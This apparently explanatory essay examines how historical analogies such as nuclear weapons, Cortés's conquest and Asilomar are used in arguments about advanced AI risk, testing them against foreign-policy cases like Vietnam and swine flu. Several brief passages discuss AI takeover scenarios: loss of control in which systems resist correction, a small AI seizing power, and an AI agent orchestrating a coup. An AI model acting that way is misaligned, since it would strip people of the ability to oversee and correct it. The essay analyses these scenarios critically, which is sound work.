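# Vetting Historical Analogies in Arguments About Advanced AI Risk

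## Historical analogies in arguments about AI risk

A historical analogy uses a past event or technology (the *source case*) to draw conclusions about a present or future one (the *target case*). In the debate about artificial intelligence, the target case is usually some question about advanced AI, meaning today's most capable systems and the stronger ones that people expect to follow, including systems that would exceed people at most tasks. Source cases include the atomic bomb, the spread of electricity and the Spanish conquest of Mexico. People who expect a catastrophe use historical analogies, as do people who expect decades of gradual change and people who regard the alarm as a panic.

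### How an analogy works

Suppose a family planning a kitchen extension expects a delay because their neighbours' extension finished two months late last year. The neighbours' extension is the *source case* and the family's is the *target case*. The *mapping* pairs each part of one with a part of the other. Here the builder is the same, the houses are much alike, and the plans are nearly identical. The *inference* carries over the delay, which is the one feature nobody can yet observe in the target case.

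The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form, with S for the source and T for the target:

1. S and T share some known features.
2. Beyond those, S had another one, Q.
3. So T will have Q too, or a close counterpart of it.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and how much support it gets depends on why S had Q, which the three lines leave out. The family should worry if the neighbours waited because the builder takes on too many jobs at once, but the matching houses and plans count for little if the delay came from an old drain collapsing under the neighbours' garden. The philosopher Mary Hesse called the similarities between two cases horizontal relations, and the links inside each case, such as the link from an overbooked builder to a late kitchen, vertical relations. A long list of horizontal relations can look impressive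 but give the conclusion no support if no vertical relation connects them to the outcome.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. So the fact that AI is software and a bomb is metal does not by itself weaken a nuclear analogy. Any difference between source and target is a *disanalogy*, but it weakens the argument only when it affects the relations that produced the outcome.

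Analogies also vary widely in strength. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from water running through pipes, because equations of the same mathematical form govern both. At the other extreme, the philosopher Thomas Reid observed in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they had inhabitants as well. Historical analogies about AI are much closer to Reid's analogy than to the engineers', because nobody has equations that cover both AI and a historical case such as the Aztec empire.

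### Evidence, illustration and counting

Someone who offers an analogy as evidence claims that the source case makes a conclusion about the target case more probable, or at least worth taking seriously, while someone who offers it only as an illustration does not. When the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, warns of "the next 9/11, enabled by AI", he uses the comparison to show readers what kind of shock to imagine. He bases his expectation of such a shock on other evidence, mainly what recent AI models have done. Another historian, Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, likewise uses the name of a past disaster for one that has not happened.

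Many uses fall somewhere in between. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the 1973 coup in Chile an analogous precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote from 36 to 44 percent six months before the army overthrew him. The paper concedes that humans carried out the whole coup, but calls it "conceivable" that an AI agent could orchestrate something similar remotely. The coup illustrates how quickly a government can fall, but it offers very little evidence that an AI could bring one down, because the Chilean army already had soldiers and guns.

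Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many do not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some borrow the vocabulary of deterrence. Others cite the sweeping plans for international control that statesmen discussed in the 1940s to make equally sweeping plans for AI sound less outlandish. Neither use commits anyone to a forecast. A third group draws warnings from what failed in nuclear history, and Hatz argues that these do not require close similarity either. That seems too generous, because a past failure is evidence that the same approach will fail now only if whatever caused the failure is still at work.

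Instead of arguing about the neighbours, the family with the kitchen could count cases by asking the builder about every extension of the past five years. Say there were twenty, and fourteen finished late. The twenty jobs are a *reference class*, a set of past cases that someone treats as the same kind of thing as the target case. The share of them that had a given outcome is the *base rate*, here 14/20, or 70 percent. The neighbours' delay is now one case among twenty, and each of the six jobs that finished on time counts as much as each late one. Vivid examples selected for ending badly do not make a reference class, because they leave out the cases that ended well, which are needed to calculate a base rate.

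A base rate is also open to every doubt about the class it is drawn from. The family must decide, for example, whether to count garages, or jobs from before the builder hired a second crew. The AI debate has the same problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). This puts AI in a class with other inventions that societies absorbed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, disputes that choice of class, so counting cases within the class more carefully cannot settle the disagreement. The reply grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

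### Why people reason about AI from the past

The phrase "advanced AI risk" covers several dangers. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. Another is misuse, in which people use the systems to cause harm, for instance by developing biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. A third is destabilising competition, in which companies or states race one another, skimp on safety, and perhaps upset the balance of power badly enough to start a war.

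No AI catastrophe has happened, but there have been smaller incidents. Ferguson cites a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their cyber operations. Incidents like these are direct evidence about present systems, and better evidence about them than any analogy. They can't be used to calculate how often catastrophes happen, because there have been none and the systems people fear most do not yet exist.

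With no cases to count, people rely on judgment, and their estimates are hard to check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Garton Ash reports that Elon Musk predicts "an age of amazing abundance" but also sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots will kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, said "My intuition is, we're toast" and gave no number.

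*Precedents for the Unprecedented* starts from the problem that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has never existed, so warnings about it are easy to dismiss as fearmongering. To make them more concrete, the essay pairs each of thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with past cases that follow a similar pattern. The cases range from Cortés and the East India Company to invasive rabbits, cancer cells and Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

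History has its own limits as evidence, and Hatz collects some of them from the nuclear literature. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can rerun the 1940s with one decision changed. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early proposals for controlling the bomb, add that the nuclear age began only once, which leaves a sample of one.

### The precedents in use and what they support

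The legal researcher Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 analogies for AI in 2023, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He sorted them by what they describe:

| Theme | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| What AI is | brain, alien, black box |
| How AI works | evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids" |
| How people relate to AI | tool, animal, slave |
| What people use AI for | adviser, weapon, "the new electricity" |
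| What side effects AI has | pollutant, driver of catastrophic risk |

Only a handful of Maas's 55 comparisons are historical. They include nuclear weapons, electricity and the Industrial Revolution, but not the European conquests. Maas notes what each comparison brings to policymakers' attention. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons highlights geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity points to widespread use across industries, the value of labour relative to capital, and inequality.

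It is less clear how much such comparisons influence people. Maas cites a 2011 study of attitudes to crime in which most participants favoured law-and-order responses, whether they read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus". The majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more emphasis on public-health-style responses. Maas also holds that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That rule is sensible for framings but too lenient for historical analogies, because many of them include predictions that events can refute.

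Nuclear weapons are the most prominent historical analogy for advanced AI. Rebecca Gibbons writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that this comparison appears to have "won out" over its rivals. People who use it nevertheless draw opposite conclusions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed an international oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

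People who expect slower change prefer analogies to electricity and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor use them to argue that AI's effects will spread gradually and that trying to plan for the later stages of this process is futile. Their guide on AI as Normal Technology says that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. A review in the law journal Jotwell draws the practical implication that it would be premature to pass new safety laws against catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas).

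People on the other side of the debate cite the European conquests. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) points out that Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and within a few years ruled an empire of several million. He concludes that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally seize a large part of the world, so a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than many people suppose.

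The 1975 Asilomar meeting implies a more hopeful lesson, that scientists can restrain their own field in time. Before any accident had occurred, biologists gathered in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, brought AI researchers to the same site in 2017 and named the resulting principles after it.

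Finally, sceptics favour analogies to past false alarms. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that new technologies from electric lighting to the internet had each set off a moral panic, and that fear of AI is another one. A milder version of this argument accepts that the upheavals were real. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Masoud Makrehchi (2025) lists seven of them, including writing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, and observes that societies eventually absorbed every one. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable but still sees a small chance of disaster on an unprecedented scale.

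### The steps of the check

Kokotajlo's analogy to the conquistadors and Andreessen's to past panics both draw on real history, but they support opposite conclusions about AI risk. Deciding how much weight each deserves takes a procedure with steps in the right order. We have to know what an analogy claims before we can judge which differences matter, and hand-picking cases biases any probability calculated from them.

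1. State the claim. Write down the source case, the target case and the inference, and say whether the conclusion is that something could happen, that it probably will, or that people should adopt some policy.
2. Test the similarities and the differences. Work out what caused the outcome in the source case, then look for a *critical difference*, a disanalogy that removes or reverses one of those causes.
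3. Choose the cases fairly. Fix an *inclusion rule*, a written condition that decides which cases enter the reference class, before looking at how the cases ended.
4. Check for *motivated reasoning*, which means searching for and weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. A useful test is whether the same case would have passed if it had pointed the other way.
5. Turn the cases into a probability. Begin with the base rate, adjust it for what sets the target case apart, and give a range wide enough to reflect how few cases there are.

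## How political leaders have misused historical analogies

Most of what scholars know about how historical analogies go wrong comes from studying foreign policy. Leaders there have to act quickly in situations they only partly understand, and their memos and meeting minutes show how they reasoned.

In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the Harvard historian Ernest May examined American decisions from the peace planning of the Second World War to Vietnam. He concluded that makers of foreign policy "ordinarily use history badly" (quoted in War on the Rocks' *History and Military Policy*). According to Blair, Lendway and Schwartz's *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024), the main reason he gave is that they rely on the first comparison that comes to mind and do not test whether it fits.

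One of May's cases is the Korean War. Before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American planners had judged South Korea not worth a war. Within a week of the invasion, President Truman committed ground troops. He later wrote that on the flight back to Washington he had thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, which Japan, Italy and Germany had seized in the 1930s while other powers stood by. In July he told Congress that the free nations had learned "the fateful lesson of the 1930's". Truman drew the comparison within hours and it reversed a considered policy, but May found little sign that anyone stopped to examine it.

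The political scientist Robert Jervis examined the psychology behind this in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), using laboratory findings and examples from the diplomacy of many countries. Jervis argued that an event shapes people's later thinking most if they lived through it, if it came early in their adult lives, if it had large consequences for them or their country, and if they know few other cases to compare it with. These conditions have little to do with whether the event resembles the problem at hand. Jervis also held that people remember what happened and pay little attention to why, so their lessons are "superficial and overgeneralized", as quoted by Blair and colleagues. A poor lesson can then last a long time because, as Jervis had argued in an earlier article, decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold.

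In *Thinking in Time* (1986), May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt tried to turn these complaints into advice. They drew on cases, including some successes, that they had taught to officials at Harvard, and devised worksheets for checking an analogy before acting on it.

### Vietnam, 1965

By early 1965 the government of South Vietnam was losing to Communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson turned an advisory mission into an American war that year with two decisions. In February he approved a bombing campaign against the North that would intensify in stages, and in July he raised American forces in the South from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow.

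Johnson had other options, including withdrawal, carrying on at the existing level, and much heavier bombing from the start. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) asks why he chose as he did. Khong read the declassified record, interviewed former officials, and worked out which option each historical comparison would have favoured. To make that possible, he divided what an analogy does for a policymaker into six diagnostic tasks:

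1. It defines the kind of situation the policymaker faces.
2. It indicates what is at stake.
3. It suggests a course of action.
4. It predicts how likely that course is to succeed.
5. It indicates whether that course is morally right.
6. It points to the dangers of taking it.

Officials drew on three competing source cases in 1965. In Korea, American troops had saved the South, but their advance towards the Chinese border had brought China into the war. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war followed within a year. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had captured a French garrison and ended France's attempt to keep Indochina. The table shows roughly what an official would have concluded from each.

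| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situation | The Communist North is attacking the South with outside backing | An expanding power is testing weak opponents | Nationalists are fighting a foreign army |
| Stakes | Containment of communism well beyond Vietnam | World peace | Limited, and smaller than the cost of a long war |
| Course of action | Send American forces | Refuse concessions | Negotiate and get out |
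| Chance of success | Good, since South Korea survived | Good, if the resistance comes early | Poor, since France lost with a large army |
| Morality | Right, because it defends a victim of aggression | Right, because giving way would betray an ally | Doubtful, because Americans would look like colonisers |
| Dangers | China may enter the war | Few in resisting; giving way brings a bigger war | Stalemate, and collapsing support at home |

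Some senior officials favored the Munich analogy. Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, told Johnson's advisers in July that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war, and reminded them of "our own indolence at Munich". Khong nevertheless judged Korea the most influential of the three analogies. An official who reasoned only from Munich had grounds to fight but no reason to hold back, and might well have preferred the heavier bombing. Korea gave reasons for both intervention and restraint, because it suggested that intervention would work but that too much force near China's border would bring in the Chinese army. This fits Johnson's decision to intervene and escalate slowly.

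The Korean analogy failed mostly at the fourth task, forecasting success. In Korea, the Americans had fought a conventional army that crossed a border, so they could push it back and hold a line. In South Vietnam, much of the enemy already lived behind any line they could hold. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that major Communist powers directed the war in Korea, whereas the conflict in Vietnam had indigenous roots. This is a critical difference under the checking procedure because it removes a cause of the earlier success. It does not invalidate the whole analogy, though. China had signalled that it might fight if Americans invaded the North, so the analogy's warning about China may well have been sound even though its forecast of success was badly wrong.

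Officials had also noticed the difference. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a long memo arguing that South Vietnam was not Korea. He pointed out that the United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government and a population that was not yet tired of war, and against a massive invasion instead of a slow infiltration. In June 1965 he added that France had lost in Vietnam with 250,000 experienced soldiers still in the field. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued in a reply memo that the French comparison wasn't useful, because France had been a divided and unstable colonial power and the United States was helping a people who had asked for help.

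This complicates May's picture of leaders who settle on the first analogy and never consider a second. Johnson's government had several analogies and written lists of the differences, but it didn't scrutinize them evenly. Bundy's points about France were mostly true, but few of them explained why the French army had lost, and the people who found the Korea analogy convincing didn't examine it as closely. Personal history probably played a part, much as Jervis would predict. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had handled Far Eastern affairs during the Korean War, and Ball had done legal work for the French government while it was fighting in Indochina.

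Khong's case for Korea's influence is careful, but it concerns one war, and Johnson had other motives for escalating slowly. He feared that conservatives would attack him for losing Vietnam, and that a full mobilisation would sink his domestic programme. Together, these fears would also have led him to a middle course. The private documents help because officials had less need to make their reasons sound good there than in speeches. Even so, it remains disputed whether analogies cause decisions or merely justify them.

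### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a young recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests found a virus of a kind that normally infects pigs. Thirteen soldiers, including the dead recruit, had fallen ill with it, and later blood tests suggested it had infected up to 230.

Health officials thought at once of 1918, when influenza killed at least half a million Americans. They had a scientific reason to, because people old enough to have lived through 1918 carried antibodies against swine flu, which suggested that the pandemic virus had been a close relative. In March, David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter, without giving a probability. When the health secretary, David Mathews, passed the warning to the White House budget office, he stated it as a projection that the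 virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". That was twice the toll he gave for 1918, and the population had roughly doubled since then.

On March 24 President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate nearly everyone in the country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress had to pass a law that shifted the liability to the government, and vaccinations did not begin until October. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that more than 40 million people received the vaccine and that the disease never reappeared. The government stopped the programme in December because doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Later research put the risk at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases. Public health agencies also lost a good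 deal of credibility.

The 1918 analogy contained two predictions, that the virus would spread and that it would kill on a vast scale. The antibody evidence suggested that most people under about fifty had no protection, so a virus that passed easily between people could spread widely. It offered hardly any support for the prediction of mass death, because antibodies respond to the proteins on a virus's surface, and similar surface proteins do not show how ill a virus will make people. Doctors in 1976 also had antibiotics against the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918.

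Officials could also have looked to the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which had each killed tens of thousands of Americans, a serious toll but far below a million. They mainly remembered that the vaccine had arrived too late in those years, and this made them hurry. They had no list of times when a new strain had infected a few people and spread no further. Meanwhile, the virus showed no sign of spreading outside Fort Dix.

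The programme was not necessarily foolish just because the pandemic never came. Even a one in fifty chance of a million deaths works out at 20,000 deaths on average, many more than the vaccine could plausibly cause. Sencer reasoned similarly that a government can bear wasted money better than avoidable deaths. Making the vaccine was therefore easy to defend, but committing in March to injecting everyone was less so. Some advisers raised the option of storing the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else, though this was also risky because influenza can spread faster than clinics can vaccinate.

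The officials did not decide in advance what news would change their minds. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without a swine flu epidemic, and the plan went ahead. *Reflections*, the chapter in which Neustadt and Fineberg draw lessons, begins with the need to build a basis for review into a programme. An analogy with 1918 could have provided one, because anyone who takes it seriously should expect the virus to be spreading by a certain date and should lower their estimate of the risk if it isn't.

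### Experiments on the effect of likeness

It is hard to tell from a case study how much a resemblance influenced a leader, because so many other considerations were present. An experimenter can vary the resemblance and hold the rest of the situation fixed. Thomas Gilovich did this in three studies, reported in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In the first two, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

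In the third study, forty-two political science undergraduates read about a small democracy threatened by an aggressive neighbour and recommended what the United States should do. Gilovich varied only incidental details. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the era of Munich. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, which recalled Vietnam. Students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention. Yet the two groups did not differ in how closely they said the crisis resembled each war, so the students seem not to have noticed what had influenced them.

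The experiment is clever but very small. Splitting 42 people between versions leaves at most about twenty in each group, so only a large difference would stand out from chance. Experiments this small can show that an effect exists, but they tend to exaggerate its size.

Larger studies have since found much weaker effects. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, ran four experiments on real events whose outcomes were still unknown. In two of them, people read either that harshness towards Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War or that appeasement at Munich had. They then read an invented news article that described American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated what Iran would do. If people applied these lessons to Iran, those who read about Versailles should have expected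 worse results from an uncompromising policy, and those who read about Munich from a conciliatory one.

Neither the first study, with 132 mostly Belgian students, nor the second, with 392 British adults, found that pattern across the whole sample. Pooling all four experiments gave an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to about half a centimetre in men's heights. The effect was three times as large, at 0.24, among people who knew less than average about the current situation. In the British study, better-informed readers of the Munich text leaned against its lesson.

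The two lines of research measure different things, since Gilovich asked for recommendations about an invented crisis and Ghilani and colleagues asked for predictions about real ones. Still, participants in the later studies received an explicit causal lesson and changed their predictions only slightly, so it is hard to believe that a mention of boxcars would sway an experienced diplomat. The result for less informed people is more worrying for a subject like advanced AI, where most of the audience has little direct knowledge with which to test a striking comparison.

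Historical analogies seem to improve a leader's standing with the public. In three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, Blair and colleagues found that when a president justified a policy with a historical analogy, the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked about as well. People apparently respond to being given a reason, and leaders can offer a historical analogy as one whether or not the comparison is sound.

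### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Neustadt and May open *Thinking in Time* with a success. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while a small group of advisers argued over what to do. Kennedy and many of the advisers at first favoured a surprise air strike.

Attorney General Robert Kennedy and George Ball compared such a strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. They used the comparison mainly to judge whether the strike would be right, the fifth of Khong's tasks, and only secondarily to predict how the world would react. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison silly. He replied that Japan had attacked without warning, whereas the United States had publicly told the Soviet Union not to put such weapons in Cuba. That difference was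 real but did not settle the matter, because a sudden strike would still have killed many people who had no chance to withdraw. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, used a rival analogy, telling the president that a blockade would be "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

Kennedy chose the blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. *Thinking in Time* credits the way the group worked. Its members had time, looked for options beyond the first, asked how things looked from Moscow, and challenged one another's comparisons.

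The peaceful outcome should not be given too much weight, because Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about, and the same discussions could have ended in a nuclear exchange. The case is instructive because of the argument over Pearl Harbor, in which someone pressed a difference between the two situations and the others had to decide whether it mattered. Ball also pressed differences in 1965, but he did not get the same hearing.

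### How often analogies mislead

Scholars have mostly studied decisions that were already famous, often because they had gone badly. Jeffrey Record, for instance, examines the downside of relying too much on Munich and Vietnam. Cases chosen this way can show in detail how an analogy misleads people, but they can't show how often that happens.

Even Munich, the most criticised analogy, has a mixed record. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes that Truman invoked it over Korea, the British prime minister Anthony Eden over Suez, and Kennedy over Cuba. South Korea survived, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but Eden's attempt to take back the Suez Canal in 1956 ended in a humiliating withdrawal under American pressure. Johnson applied the same lesson in Vietnam and lost. According to FPRI (2016), an American foreign policy think tank, both Munich and Vietnam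 were ubiquitous in George H. W. Bush's approach to the Gulf War of 1990–91, which drove Iraq out of Kuwait within weeks of the first air strikes. Three of these five cases ended more or less as the leader had hoped. Because all five are famous, they can't establish how often the analogy succeeds or fails, but they suggest that it doesn't always mislead.

Critics also disagree about what counts as misuse. May treated Truman's reasoning in 1950 as a warning. American Diplomacy defends the view that outside Communist powers directed the Korean War, and the comparison with the 1930s is much more reasonable if that view is right. The lessons drawn from an event can also change. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes how supporters of military intervention recast the Vietnam War as one America could have won, so that it would support the lesson they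 preferred.

The historian William Inboden accepts that policymakers often misuse history, but he argues that they use it in more ways than their critics recognise, and that prediction is only one of them. An official who remembers an earlier failure and drops a bad idea leaves much less for historians to study than one who starts a war. If officials often drop bad ideas this way, the published record makes analogies look more dangerous than they are. The record may also miss cases where a bad analogy persuaded leaders to do nothing and nobody wrote down why.

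To find out how often analogies mislead, researchers would have to examine every decision of a given kind over a fixed period, including those in which nobody mentioned history, and judge the reasoning without knowing the outcomes. None of the four books attempted this, so their evidence is poor grounds for dismissing an argument about AI merely for relying on a historical analogy. A critic still has to find the fault in the particular comparison, as Ball did with Korea.

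## Stating exactly what the analogy is meant to show

Ball could argue with the Korean analogy because his colleagues had drawn a forecast from it, that American troops would save South Vietnam. "AI is like the atomic bomb" gives a critic nothing comparable to argue with until somebody says what is supposed to follow. The first step of the check is therefore to replace the comparison with a sentence or two containing four things:

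1. the outcome in the source case
2. the supposed cause of that outcome
3. the feature of AI that matches the cause
4. the predicted outcome for AI, with a date or a condition

Written out in full, Andreessen's comparison with past panics might read: "Electric lighting and the internet frightened people but caused no catastrophe, because people exaggerate the dangers of unfamiliar technology. AI is unfamiliar too, so no accident or attack involving AI will kill more than 10,000 people before 2040." The number and date are invented, and Andreessen might prefer others. Writing the argument out makes a gap in the reasoning easy to see. Unfamiliarity explains why people feared electric lighting, but not why it turned out fairly safe. Its safety owed more to fuses, insulation and wiring codes. People can be just as frightened of a technology that really is dangerous.

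A forecast without a date or a condition can never be proved wrong, because its author can always say that the event is still coming. If nobody can sensibly name a date, a condition is enough, such as "within two years of the first AI system that can run a company unaided". A critic who fills in the four items for someone else should use wording that person would accept. Otherwise, the check will test a weaker argument than the one the person made.

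### Neustadt and May's questions

In *Thinking in Time*, Neustadt and May want officials to question the present situation before they look for a precedent. Listing likenesses and differences comes later, but short accounts of the book, such as Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers*, tend to describe only those lists.

Officials first sort what they believe into three columns: known, unclear and presumed. A presumption is something people treat as true but couldn't show to be true, and decisions often depend on one. In the swine flu affair, the infections at Fort Dix belonged under "known", further spread under "unclear", and a death toll like that of 1918 under "presumed". Mathews treated that toll as known when he projected a million deaths.

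Neustadt and May also advise asking "What's the story?" before "What's the problem?". They call this the Goldberg Rule, after Avram Goldberg, a supermarket executive who asked managers the first question when they brought him problems. An official who follows the rule draws up a timeline that starts well before the crisis, then asks who did what and why. The order matters because the wording of a problem brings certain precedents to mind. An official who starts with "How do we win the AI race?" will probably think of the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings, while one who first traces how a handful of companies came to train ever larger models, and what each hoped to gain, may notice causes that neither precedent shares.

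The book offers "Alexander's question", also from the swine flu affair, as a way to test presumptions. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, sat on the committee that advised the government on vaccines. At a meeting in March 1976, he asked what new information would make the group change its mind about vaccinating the whole country. His colleagues avoided the question. Alexander leaned towards storing the vaccine, but he spoke so mildly that some of them later only vaguely remembered it. They could have answered simply, for example that they would switch to storing the vaccine if no outbreak had appeared outside Fort Dix by August. Anyone who relies on a historical analogy can likewise write down which events, by when, would make them trust it less.

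### How close the two cases have to be

How closely AI has to resemble the source case depends on what the analogy is for. Hatz catalogues purposes from research that compares AI with the nuclear domain, which she takes to include the technology, the treaties, deterrence theory and Cold War rivalry.

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history or theory. She dropped any that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. She grouped the remaining 43 by the problem they addressed: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

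This method suits her question of what researchers do with the analogy. It is much less useful for judging whether they are right to use it, because the sample would exclude a sceptic who concluded that nuclear history holds no lessons for AI and so recommended nothing.

Hatz holds that researchers who use the analogy for concepts, for warnings or to widen the range of options need some common ground between nuclear technology and AI, but not close similarity. She adds that differences can also be informative for warnings, since it is useful to know that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would not work for AI.

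An analogy can supply a useful concept without supporting a forecast. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage it. The concept helps people ask whether rivals could detect such a bid in time and stop it, and it would still be useful if the answer were no. But anyone who predicts that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace is making a forecast, and has to show that whatever made nuclear deterrence hold is also present with AI.

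An analogy needs the least similarity between cases when it is used to widen the range of options being considered. In the 1940s governments discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, which shows that serious people can discuss such a proposal. Those governments did not agree to it, so the example is no evidence that governments would accept a similar one.

Hatz's claim is weakest for warnings. She cites Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, so AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that secrecy will keep their rivals far behind. Bombs and software can differ in many ways without weakening this argument, but it fails if rivals have no spies in the AI companies or if the secrets are too hard to steal, because then the cause of the leak is missing. The opposite kind of warning, that something worked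 for nuclear technology but will fail for AI, depends on a difference that removes the cause of the original success. For example, critics of an international inspectorate for AI point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium.

A warning is a forecast of failure, so it has to meet the same standard as any other forecast, even if the two cases have little else in common.

### The Asilomar claim

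People often cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA as proof that scientists can voluntarily pause dangerous work. To apply the Goldberg Rule, we start with the story of what happened there.

The events that led to the Asilomar conference began in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, where two graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, were planning to combine DNA from different organisms. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how this work, some of which the laboratory abandoned, caused both fear and excitement. In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of scientists at MIT to discuss the hazards. Their open letter, published in *Science* that July, asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. These were chiefly experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance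 to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic technique and would have to limit their own work.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. After a seven-month pause, about 150 scientists and several lawyers met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the conference led to the safety guidelines that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued in 1976.

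The popular lesson from this story can mean at least two things. The weak version is that scientists once paused work they thought dangerous without a law forcing them to, so AI developers could do it too. This version requires hardly any similarity between the two cases. A strong version, with all four items filled in, might be: "In 1974 biologists everywhere put off certain experiments for seven months, because the leaders of the field asked them to and the few laboratories able to do the work trusted one another to wait. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI. So if the heads of those companies jointly call for a halt to a named kind of training, all the companies will observe it for at least six months."

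The table sorts the main facts behind the strong version.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | The signatories held back their own work; no breach of the moratorium has come to light; research resumed under precautions | A few companies lead the field, and some have paused parts of their own work |
| Unclear | Why people complied; whether secret state laboratories did | Whether one company could tell that another was still training |
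| Presumed | The pause would have held if it had been longer or had cost more | Rival companies would trust one another as the biologists did |

The supposed cause, trust within a small field, is in the "unclear" row. Biologists may have complied because they respected the signatories or because the hazards worried them. They may also have feared that funders would cut off anyone who carried on, or that politicians would impose something stricter. These reasons would apply to AI differently. For example, an AI company that pays for its own research doesn't depend on a public funder.

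"Universally" is also hard to verify. In the same years the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that aimed to use the new genetics, and a letter in *Science* probably would not have held it back.

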